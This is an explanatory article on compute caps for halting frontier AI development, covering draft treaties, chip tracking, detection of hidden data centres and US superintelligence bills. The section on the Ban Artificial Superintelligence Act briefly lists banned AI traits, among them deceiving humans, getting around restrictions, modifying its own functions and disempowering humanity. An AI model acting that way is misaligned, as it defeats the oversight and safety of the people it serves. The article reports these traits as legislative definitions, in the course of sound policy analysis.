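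The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Inspectors could monitor and pause the approved runs. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s in one place or one network would have to keep it at a declared site, where inspectors could see how the owner used it.

| Draft | Training banned above | Approval, reporting or oversight from | Other limits |
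|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil's treaty (2023) | 10^24 FLOP | 10^21 FLOP | Human-level AI banned at any size |
| *A Narrow Path* (2024) | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s |
| *Keep the Future Human* (March 2025) | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s for running a model |
| Scholefield and colleagues (March 2025) | No fixed cap | A compute threshold | Pause if audits find unacceptable risk |
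| Al Ramiah and colleagues (June 2025) | 10^25 FLOP | – | Ceilings built into chips |
| Scher and colleagues (November 2025) | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP for training older models further; 16 H100s outside monitored sites |

MIRI's draft would let people keep using models from before the agreement, whatever their size, whereas Miotti and Wasil's treaty banned possession and use of any model above the cap. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had exceeded 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Developers have published the parameters of many of these, so nobody could take back all the copies. A government has a better chance of stopping large modifications, so the draft bans using more than 10^23 FLOP to train an old model further.

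This lower limit would have stopped the training that turned DeepSeek-V3 into DeepSeek-R1, one of the best-known advances of the period. That training took several times 10^23 FLOP, by MIRI's rounded estimates. Developers could still adapt old models to particular tasks, which usually takes far less computing power.

The draft also closes some loopholes in earlier definitions. It defines training as any process that adjusts a model's parameters, so reinforcement learning counts in full. It counts operations either as performed or as their 16-bit equivalent, whichever gives the higher total, so a developer cannot reduce the count by switching to a longer or shorter number format. The 32-bit definition in the 2023 treaty would have allowed this.

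The head of the coalition's technical body could grant exceptions for safety tests and other uses that seem safe. Some of the excepted runs could exceed 10^24 FLOP under supervision. Developers could expect approval by default for smaller ones.

### Sixteen chips

The limit on unmonitored chips follows from the limits on training. Scher and colleagues assume that someone trains in the 8-bit format, in which an H100 peaks at about 2 × 10^15 operations per second, and achieves 50 per cent utilisation, which they consider optimistic but realistic:

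16 × (2 × 10^15) × 0.5 = 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s

At that speed, 16 chips reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week, 10^23 in about ten weeks and 10^24 in about two years. A small group could therefore easily carry out a run that needed approval without getting it, but would struggle to reach the prohibited size. The 10^23 run is probably more worrying. In ten weeks, the group could train a powerful old model with public parameters up to the limit for such models, and in a few more weeks go well past it.

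Scher and colleagues chose a limit of 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, partly to avoid affecting ordinary people. That many H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a few old games consoles would not reach the limit. A higher limit would make dangerous runs easier, while a lower one would require finding smaller clusters, which would be very hard. They suspect that even 16 is difficult to enforce, but think the coalition might have to lower the limit to eight.

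Someone could also divide a large cluster into small ones. Ten groups of 16 chips that worked together perfectly would reach 10^24 FLOP in 73 days. The draft therefore counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if they work together on a task, or if the connections between machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second, which is faster than a home internet connection. An unmonitored cluster also may not have more total memory than 16 H100s, and owners may not move chips between sites to avoid monitoring.

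Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. The owner of a few dozen chips might have to move them into a monitored building and use them over the internet, as cloud customers already do.

### A cap below existing models

Scher and colleagues set the cap slightly below the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3 and far below that of the largest models of 2025, although MIRI did not think any of these models could cause the kind of catastrophe it fears. The largest run at the time had used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would take 16 H100s almost 2,000 years at 50 per cent utilisation and 16-bit precision. A reader on LessWrong argued that, since no catastrophe had followed, the agreement should allow any run with less effective computation, meaning computation adjusted for improvements in method.

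MIRI replies that so little is known that the situation is like driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake hard. It also thinks the best models may already be close to some dangerous abilities. AI companies had begun to say they could not rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If many people had such a system, governments would find it much harder to stop research on better training methods.

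The fog comparison leaves out that companies have already trained models with up to 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The danger therefore lies either in larger runs or in something the tests have missed. MIRI takes the second possibility seriously because testers may fail to bring out what a model can do, or may not examine how it behaves in the wider world.

MIRI also answers that 10^24 FLOP will produce a more capable model later than it does now. It expected an agreement to take one or two years to come into effect. If methods improve threefold a year, then after two years 10^24 FLOP will achieve what took 9 × 10^24 at the start. If they improve tenfold a year, it will achieve what took 10^26. This is a good reason not to judge the cap by the models of 2025. But companies would probably keep training their largest models with the newest methods until the agreement began. If none of those models caused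 a catastrophe, a smaller run of 10^25 FLOP with the same methods would be unlikely to cause one.

The low cap is more useful as a margin for the years after that. The largest run of 2025 used about 5 × 10^26 operations, 500 times the cap of 10^24. If secret research kept improving methods threefold a year, a legal run could match that run after 5.7 years. At tenfold a year, it would take 2.7 years. Scher and colleagues want to be able to halt development for decades, so they also need to slow the improvement of methods.

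They also argue for stopping early because, once a company has trained a model that is dangerous to run, governments have to control how people use chips to run models as well as to train them. Inspectors can tell training from ordinary use fairly easily, because training needs much faster connections between chips. Telling harmless use from dangerous use is far harder, and inspectors might need to see what people ask their AI systems to do.

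A low cap also makes violations harder to detect, because a run of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000 chips is much harder to notice than one of 10^26 on 100,000 chips. MIRI knew this but gave it little weight. MIRI rejects the stricter aim of preventing any advance on existing models, which would suit people who worry about jobs. It would accept somewhat more capable AI if it knew how much more was safe. Since it doesn't know, it recommends staying below the frontier.

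A commenter on the LessWrong version of MIRI's explanation suggested starting from what governments can enforce. The commenter thought it possible that someone could build a superintelligence with 10^20 FLOP, or about 27 hours on a single H100. No inspector could reliably prevent that, so the commenter thought a plan should not depend on preventing it. MIRI's draft assumes that building a superintelligence takes much more computation than this and will continue to do so.

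### Banning research on better methods

The draft would therefore restrict research as well as training. It covers methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, ways of training across many separate small clusters, better techniques for making AI chips, and more efficient chip designs. Officials would class each activity as either controlled, meaning they would monitor it, or prohibited. Governments would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, climate models or medical diagnosis, could continue as long as it did not advance general abilities.

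Scher and colleagues say they are not excited about restricting research, which they think is normally a bad idea, but they see no alternative. As methods improve, they argue, inspectors would have to watch ever smaller clusters, and eventually home computers would be powerful enough to be dangerous. They doubt that governments could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

Progress can also come suddenly and with little warning. The paper cites an estimate that the Transformer cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 at once, equal to nearly two years of progress at the average rate. An approach other than today's neural networks might need far less computation and make every figure in the treaty irrelevant, so the draft allows officials to extend the restrictions to other kinds of AI.

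Approving training runs would give officials one way to enforce the research ban. Runs from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP could use only techniques on a list that the coalition maintains. If a developer's code contained a new technique, inspectors would reject it and have evidence that someone had done forbidden research. They would also learn from the approved models whether AI was still becoming more capable at a fixed amount of computation. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would escape this check, though researchers often test new ideas on small models first.

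The other checks concern people. The United States and China would interview researchers who used to work on restricted topics, track where they work now, and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. Those groups are small enough to monitor, but about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. The smaller groups matter most while frontier work needs rare skills and large clusters, and would matter less if secret research made training cheaper or if existing AI systems could do the research.

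Such restrictions have precedents. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapon design secret from the moment anyone thought of it, even outside the government. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an account of how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether the law violates freedom of speech. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists themselves agreed not to do certain experiments with recombinant DNA. After the Soviet Union collapsed, an international centre paid former Soviet nuclear scientists to do peaceful work, and a similar scheme could support AI researchers who lost their jobs under the treaty.

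Scher and colleagues acknowledge that precedents show that a measure is feasible, not that it will succeed. Nuclear research is an easier case in one respect, because a person who learns how a bomb works still needs uranium or plutonium to build one, whereas someone who learns a more efficient training method needs only chips, and fewer of them than before.

Deciding what to ban would also be hard. The treaty is meant to give researchers time to make AI safe, but a better way of training a model to follow instructions may also make it more useful and capable. The draft leaves such cases to a research division in the coalition's technical body. If the division is too lenient, safety research will become a cover for work on stronger AI, and if it is too strict, it will block much of the safety work that the halt is meant to allow time for.

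### Who could change the limits

The draft exists in more than one version, with the same numbers but a change in who has the power to apply them. What appears to be an older version is on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Under Article IV of that version, an international agency reviews planned runs from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP. If the agency does not answer within 30 days, the developer may begin, although the agency can extend the period. Its executive council can grant exceptions by a two-thirds vote. The agency keeps what it learns about a run confidential unless it finds a violation.

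The revised paper no longer treats silence as consent. An American and a Chinese inspector must both be present at the site and approve the run in writing. The technical body passes information about declared runs to both governments. It can still grant exceptions, but the United States and China, the two initial members of the executive council, each have a veto.

This is probably closer to what the two governments would accept, since neither would trust an independent agency with its security. It is less attractive to everyone else. A French company that wanted to train a modest-sized model would need permission from both Washington and Beijing, and would have to show their inspectors its code and data.

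The revised paper also specifies who can change the thresholds, which the 2023 treaty had left unclear. The head of the technical body can change them immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both governments approve it. If training methods escaped the research ban, the cap would have to be lowered repeatedly, and either government could block each reduction.

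## Enforcing a limit: tracking chips and finding hidden ones

Whatever compute limit a treaty sets, each government will want to know that the others are keeping to it. Scher and colleagues' proposal relies on inspectors inside every large cluster, but inspectors can only visit clusters they know about.

Technical work on this problem is older than the draft treaties. Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, published *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* in March 2023, the month of the pause letter. In the paper, whose title refers to a language model, he explained how a government could verify limits on training runs.

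### Shavit's scheme

Under this scheme, software built into each AI chip stores a short digital fingerprint of the part of the model in the chip's memory. It does this at random moments, about once every ten days. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, including the settings, the data in the order it was used, and intermediate versions of the model. When inspectors find a fingerprint, the developer has to show which run produced it.

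Inspectors test a transcript by repeating a few short stretches of the training and comparing the results with the intermediate versions of the model that the developer saved. They use a computer that both sides trust and that has no outside connection, so they never see the data or the model. A genuine transcript shows how much computation the run used.

Inspectors don't have to examine every chip. They draw chips at random from an international directory of owners, and check the serial number, the fingerprints and any signs of tampering. A single incriminating chip is enough. If a forbidden run used a share q of an owner's chips, the chance that s inspections include at least one of them is

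1 − (1 − q)^s

If the run used 1,000 of an owner's 100,000 chips, about 230 inspections give a 90 per cent chance of catching it. Smaller runs leave traces on fewer chips, so they take more inspections to find. Shavit calculated how many inspections a year would catch a run with 90 per cent probability within 30 days of its end:

| Size of run | Owner of 100,000 H100s | 10 million H100s worldwide |
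|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP (GPT-3) | 24,300 | 2.4 million |
| 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP | 60 | 6,020 |

Lowering the limit tenfold takes about ten times as many inspections. Shavit estimated that enforcing a limit of 10^25 FLOP would take 232 inspectors, each checking 1,000 chips a year, assuming a world with ten million chips that are each three times as fast as an H100. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021. By the same arithmetic, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would take about 2,300 inspectors, and a limit of 10^26 FLOP would take about 23.

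These figures cover only runs at least twice as large as the limit, and inspectors may find the evidence after the run has ended. That is enough for a reporting rule but not for a cap, which is meant to stop anyone from completing the model. Shavit suggested looking for runs at a fraction of the limit and sampling continuously, which would again take more inspections.

Other parts of the scheme were unsolved. Researchers had already fooled earlier versions of the transcript check with forged records, and a government hiding a large run could afford an expensive forgery. Inspectors could not easily tell a chip training a language model from one modeling the climate. Companies had also already bought hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features. Shavit accepted that, because of these older chips, the scheme could not reliably detect runs below a certain size.

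### What European officials can check now

The European Union can't wait for such chips, because its AI Act already requires developers to notify the European Commission about models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission's scientific service, the Joint Research Centre, asked outside experts how officials could verify what developers report. In *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) advised developers to notify the Commission when they commit their machines to a run, usually between a few days and two weeks before training starts. They judged that the technology for Shavit's full scheme did not exist yet.

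Under one proposal, officials would ask developers for two estimates of the computing power used in a declared run, one based on the model and its data and the other on the hardware. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, but a difference of more than a factor of ten would be evidence of cheating. Officials could make a third estimate from the electricity used. All three estimates depend on information from the developer, so a developer could avoid detection by submitting false figures that are consistent with each other.

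Cloud companies could provide a more independent check, since they already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long. But about 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe, so European officials would need help from other governments. The check is also less useful when the cloud company and the developer belong to the same group, as they do at Google.

To find undeclared runs, officials could require cloud companies to identify large customers, ask chip sellers to report large sales, and keep a map of known clusters. Employees who report violations already have legal protection. Erben and colleagues would reserve satellite images and other intrusive methods for those suspected of persistent cheating. They also suggest estimating a model's training computation from its test scores, but this method might have flagged an unusually efficient model such as DeepSeek-R1 even if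 its developer had reported everything correctly.

These methods are adequate for a rule that triggers tests and paperwork. A tenfold discrepancy would be far more serious under a cap, because it is as large as the gap between a limit of 10^24 and one of 10^25.

### Keeping monitored chips within the rules

In *How to Catch a GPU*, published in July, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examined how eight proposals for international agreements would be enforced at ever lower thresholds. Both work at the Existential Risk Observatory, and Raymond Koopmanschap helped write the 2025 blueprint for a worldwide pause. They divide enforcement into three tasks for inspectors: keeping the chips they already monitor within the rules, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared.

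For monitored chips, Koopmanschap and Barten follow MIRI's draft. Owners move their chips into known buildings, where inspectors have constant physical access. Inspectors check what the machines are doing with tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and security features in the chips, and they rerun some of the declared work. If they can't tell whether a group of chips is being used within the rules, they switch it off. As a last resort, they cut power to the whole building, which is reliable but also stops all legal work there.

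This depends on being able to monitor chips that lack modern security features. Inspectors might monitor these from outside the chip, but Koopmanschap and Barten consider it an open question whether that would cover every case. They also don't explain how the United States and China would each check that the other's inspectors were doing their job.

They think a lower threshold makes this task more expensive, because more organisations own enough chips to break the rules. But they think it does not fundamentally weaken enforcement, because inspectors monitor each chip individually. That seems right if the supervision is constant and thorough. Otherwise, a small run is easier to hide inside a large, legal data centre than a large one. At 40 per cent utilisation, 100,000 H100s complete 10^24 FLOP in seven hours. Just 1 per cent of those chips could complete the same run in a month, while the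 rest are used to serve customers. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take up the entire site for a month.

### Following new chips from the factory

It is plausible to track new chips because so few companies can make them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, four steps in production have very few suppliers:

- **Lithography:** only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on silicon.
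- **Fabrication:** TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all of the most advanced processors.
- **Memory:** SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron are the only producers of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.
- **Packaging:** TSMC also dominates the process that joins processor and memory into one unit, and no alternative matches its scale and quality.

Inspectors would register each chip and follow it through fabrication, testing, packaging and installation in a monitored building. Shavit proposed filming key machines continuously and keeping a chain of custody in which whoever last held a missing chip is responsible for it. Under the scheme Koopmanschap and Barten describe, governments would normally refuse any transfer outside the monitored system and stop production at any factory that inspectors could not track. If tracking failed altogether, governments could halt chip production.

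Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The number of chips has grown more slowly because newer chips are more powerful. From the second quarter of 2026 to the third, Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, doubled the computing power it shipped but shipped only about 65 per cent more chips.

American export controls, which have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, give some idea of what can go wrong. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in chips with the computing power of about 660,000 H100s, roughly a third of China's computing power and 3 per cent of the world's. The range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. In the largest case, American prosecutors accuse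 employees of a server manufacturer of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips.

A treaty with a registry and regular inspections should do much better than rules that mainly restrict sales, especially if China helped to enforce it. But even a little smuggling matters when the cap is low. One per cent of those smuggled chips, or 6,600 H100s, could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in less than five days, but would need more than a year for one of 10^26.

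Koopmanschap and Barten accept that theft becomes a bigger problem as the number of chips needed for a violation falls, but they see no number at which tracking stops working. They expect secret chip factories to remain impossible for some years. If simpler chips become enough for a dangerous run, a secret factory might become feasible, but it would still be easier to find than the small clusters inspectors would be searching for by then.

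The supply chain may also become less concentrated. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as the Chinese company Huawei in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028, as Chinese memory production grows. Inspectors would have to monitor China's factories too if it joined the treaty, and its growing production would go unmonitored if it didn't.

### Finding chips that nobody declared

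If inspectors track every new chip, hidden stocks can't grow, so the search for old chips is mainly a problem at the start of an agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten still consider this search the task most likely to fail. Two of the eight proposals they compared, Aguirre's plan and the pause blueprint that Koopmanschap co-wrote, contain no measures for it.

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had located facilities holding 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and had traced 15.7 million to an owner. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million belonged to unidentified owners in China and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown buyers. They think further work could trace many of these, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

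"Traced" overstates what these figures show. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that they are statistical estimates from company accounts, analysts and press reports, and that they show who owns the chips but not where they are. The estimates for China leave out smuggled chips. An inspector would need better records to find a particular chip.

The 15 per cent figure, however, is out of date. It comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, written when the database covered 13 large American sites. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity by 3 December 2026, with a likely range of 30 to 79 per cent. Epoch's researchers start from news reports, company announcements and building permits, then look in satellite images for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. When they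 read that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched the county for freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings because they looked like those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

The method also works in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates, partly from satellite images, that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of computing equipment, equal to about 81,000 H100s. But Epoch mostly looks for very large sites that their owners have not tried to hide, and it acknowledges that it probably misses many sites below 100 megawatts. Some Amazon buildings that hold tens of thousands of AI chips have no obvious cooling equipment outside.

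Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect sites above about 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 H100s. A site of this size has cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on such a small building. A site a tenth as large has cooling equipment that looks like a hospital's or hotel's. A site with 100 H100s fits into a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. Electricity records can't single out a site that small either, since millions of American businesses use as much power.

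The 10-megawatt figure comes from one study, in which a computer program recognised every data centre in its sample above that size and none of the four below it. With so few smaller sites tested, the true limit could be somewhat lower, and intelligence agencies may have better methods. The limit could also be higher if the owner is hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they thought the largest would be hard to conceal.

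### What a site of that size can do

At 40 per cent utilisation, 10,000 H100s perform 4 × 10^18 FLOP/s. The table shows how long sites of different sizes would take to reach three proposed or existing thresholds. Training with 8-bit numbers would roughly halve these times.

| Site | Power | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | 100 MW | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |
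| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | 3 days | 29 days | almost 10 months |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | 29 days | almost 10 months | 8 years |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 MW | almost 10 months | 8 years | 79 years |

A cap of 10^26 FLOP is therefore roughly the lowest that satellite images can help enforce, because anyone who wants to exceed it within a year needs a site large enough to recognise in them. A lower cap is safer in principle but much harder to enforce. Someone could exceed a cap of 10^24 FLOP in a year with 100 H100s, and finding those chips depends on sales records, informers and intelligence.

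Epoch AI's nine-month limit on useful training runs depends on competition. Under a worldwide ban, a developer that broke the ban would have fewer rivals and might accept a two-year run. It could then reach 10^26 operations with only about 4,000 H100s, fewer than a nine-month run would need.

Inspectors also have to find the site early. If they discover 10,000 undeclared chips after a month of use, the owner could already have completed ten training runs of 10^24 FLOP, but only a tenth of a 10^26 FLOP run. To enforce a low cap, inspectors would need to notice the building during construction, which takes months and is clearly visible in satellite images.

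A lower cap does little to limit what a hidden site can achieve. Suppose inspectors find every site with more than 10,000 H100s but no smaller ones. A cheat can then reach about 10^26 FLOP in ten months, whatever the legal limit. If that limit is also 10^26, the cheat gains almost nothing over honest developers, but if it is 10^24, the cheat can train with a hundred times the computation allowed to anyone else. This is a serious argument against setting the cap far below what inspectors can detect. MIRI's best answer is probably that a low cap restrains the many developers who would obey it, and that MIRI's proposed ban on research would stop cheats from getting better training methods from those developers.

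Better training methods would make the problem worse, because ever smaller sites could do what 10,000 H100s can do today. More efficient chips have a similar effect. Epoch AI's figures for the Huawei site imply about 2.1 kilowatts per H100 equivalent. It estimates that OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has 824 megawatts of power and just over a million H100 equivalents, or about 0.8 kilowatts each. A 10-megawatt building could hold about 4,800 H100 equivalents with Huawei's chips and about 12,000 with the newer American ones.

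### Training spread over many sites

The calculation so far is based on a run in one building, but *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes how this is changing. Each site trains its own copy of the model on part of the data, and the sites regularly combine their updates. This used to require extremely fast connections, but newer methods exchange updates up to 500 times less often, so in principle an ordinary internet connection can be enough.

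Large companies have innocent reasons to train this way. The biggest runs need well over 100 megawatts, which is hard to obtain in one place, and OpenAI and Google have already used several data centres for a single model. Kryś and colleagues call this distributed training, as distinct from decentralised training, in which volunteers contribute chips and no central organisation is in control. Start-ups that aim for decentralised training have trained models of about 10 billion parameters on chips on different continents. These models do worse on tests than others of their size. They are also small, and training one on a trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below every proposed cap.

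If training were decentralised on a large scale, inspectors would have no single building to find, and no single operator could switch the run off. Even a company coordinating the whole run could split it among several cloud providers, much as criminals split cash deposits to stay below a bank's reporting limit. Kryś and colleagues think the providers would have trouble noticing this unless they shared information.

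*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the largest training runs could become harder to detect within a decade. It also cites a more radical critic, Mueller, who argues that computing for AI is "just distributed computing", so governments could control it only by controlling all distributed computing, which he considers unrealistic at best. His argument goes too far for the runs that most caps are meant to stop because, as Kryś and colleagues point out, the new methods change where the chips can be but not how many a run needs. A developer who needs 10,000 H100s still has to obtain them, and a registry would still show that they were missing.

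Spreading a training run across many small sites makes chip tracking more important and searching for large buildings less useful. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concludes that this weakens rules that require only large clusters to register, and recommends whistleblower protections, chip tracking, forensic accounting and limits on a cluster's memory.

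Inspectors would also have to visit many more sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that if developers can pool small clusters, someone has to monitor those too. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres of all kinds above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, the size of a site with 100 H100s.

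## 2025 and 2026: bans defined by capability and halts to data centres

While specialists worked out how to enforce FLOP limits, the largest campaigns stopped asking the public to support such limits. From October 2025 their main demand was a ban on superintelligence, which they defined by what it can do. In the US Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders first tried to stop the construction of data centres and then proposed a superintelligence ban that included a compute threshold.

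The campaigns likely had several reasons to stop specifying a compute limit. In 2023 an advocate could suggest a cap near the compute used to train the largest existing model. By late 2025 a low cap would have outlawed new versions of familiar products, while a high cap looked less safe each time a model outperformed one trained with more compute. A specific figure could also cause disagreement among allies.

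### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025. Its preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) quotes this one-sentence demand among the reasons for the bill.

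The statement contains no compute limit. The institute's 2023 letter had called for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4. The ban proposed in the statement has no end date, but it would let companies train stronger models as long as they are not developing superintelligence.

The deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it. So did Steve Wozniak, who had also signed the 2023 letter; Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; and Prince Harry. It seems unlikely that such a varied group would have agreed on a specific compute threshold, such as 10^25 or 10^26 operations.

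The statement sets no test for either condition. It doesn't specify who could declare a consensus or how many scientists would have to agree. AI researchers have disagreed about the danger for years, so a determined minority might keep the ban in force after most of the field thought the problem solved. Carlsmith objects to rules of this kind because they could remain in force after waiting had begun to do more harm than good. Someone who thinks a mistake would be irreversible may accept that risk.

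The bigger gap is in deciding when the ban begins to apply. A company that trains a somewhat better model every few months can say each time that the new model is not superintelligence, and it may be wrong only the last time. Officials would need either a size limit or a list of warning signs to know which run to stop.

By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed a ControlAI statement that said superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security and asked the government for binding rules on the most powerful systems. PauseAI organised a letter in August 2025 in which 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. Neither text gave a FLOP figure, but both groups kept the figure of 10^25 FLOP in their more detailed proposals.

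### A halt to building data centres

Sanders introduced the moratorium bill, S.4214, on 25 March 2026 and announced it with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. The bill would halt all new and ongoing construction and upgrades of AI data centres until Congress passed certain other laws. It would not limit training runs themselves.

The bill treats connected sites under common ownership or control as one data centre. Such a site is covered if it meets either of two tests:

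- its owner or operator uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale";
- it has more than 20 megawatts of power, and it can either deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or cool its hardware with liquid.

The bill does not define "at scale", so the first test could cover quite small sites. An inspector can check the second test from the power connection and cooling equipment, without knowing about the software. A 20-megawatt site holds roughly 20,000 H100s, which could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in under five months at 40 per cent utilisation.

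The moratorium would end only when Congress had passed laws with three sets of protections. The government would have to approve AI products as safe and effective before their release. Workers would have to share in the economic gains, with policies to prevent AI from displacing them. New data centres could not raise consumers' electricity bills, worsen climate change or receive subsidies, and would have to provide union jobs and have the consent of nearby communities. One of these laws would also have to state expressly that the moratorium is over. Only this last requirement has practical force, because a later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of the others.

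Safety from advanced AI is only one of the bill's purposes, and this affects what officials would look at. The Secretary of Energy would publish quarterly reports on every AI data centre, covering eleven subjects that include water, noise, wages and cooling chemicals, but not the size of the training runs at the site or what the models can do.

The moratorium would therefore limit training only indirectly. Existing sites could keep running. If it had taken effect at the end of 2026, OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, with about a million H100 equivalents, could still have completed a run of 10^27 FLOP in about a month. The halt would mainly prevent the next few-fold increase in computing capacity. If "upgrading" includes replacing old chips with new ones, which the bill leaves open, the halt would also come close to a freeze on chip stocks, which would remove most of the compute overhang. Companies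 could still stockpile chips in warehouses, however.

The bill would ban exports of computing hardware for large-scale AI to any country without comparable laws. Those laws would have to cover wealth sharing and data centre jobs as well as safety, so hardly any country would qualify at first, and the United States would not either. The bill's findings cite Demis Hassabis, who said in 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing too, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on a similar condition. An American building freeze with an export ban puts pressure on other countries, but it does not meet that condition.

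### What the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would prohibit

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced a more direct measure on 3 September 2026 and released the text on 23 September. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S.5493) would create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to enforce three rules:

| Rule | What triggers it | When a company can tell |
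|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban on superintelligence | Performance above humans in most domains, or the ability to destroy or disempower humanity | Once a model exists to test |
| Ban on "precursor" systems | Any one of six listed traits | During or after training |
| Pause on advanced AI, then government approval | 10^25 operations at first | Before training |

Sanders and Casar narrowed their bill's definition of superintelligence in September. Their first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so, which would have banned human-level AI too. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill as introduced covers systems that outperform humans in most domains or tasks. A system also qualifies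 if it can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, regardless of how its performance compares with that of humans.

The ban on precursors is much broader. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in a libertarian magazine, quotes the definition of a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. That phrase could cover almost any improvement, so the definition depends mostly on the six traits it lists. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. Nobody could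 develop, fund, possess or deploy a system with even one of the traits. The ban on deployment includes use inside the company that built the system, which the Senate bill of December 2024 did not restrict.

People who break the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty that Sanders and Casar compare to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the summary calls the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means forced dissolution. Employees could also be banned from the industry for ten years, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*.

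### The pause and its threshold

The third rule does use compute. Stan reports that the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines an advanced system as one trained with 10^25 or more operations. Europe uses the same threshold to require tests and reports, but the Act would stop work on such models. The pause would not affect most universities and small companies, because a run of that size costs around $10 million.

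The pause would start at once and end when the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules, with no deadline. An administration could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or end it quickly by setting lenient rules.

After the pause, a company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the department. It would have to submit a plan before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public. The department would have complete access to the company's digital and physical infrastructure, including its data centres. This licensing system is similar to the one Sam Altman described to the Senate in 2023, but with much harsher penalties.

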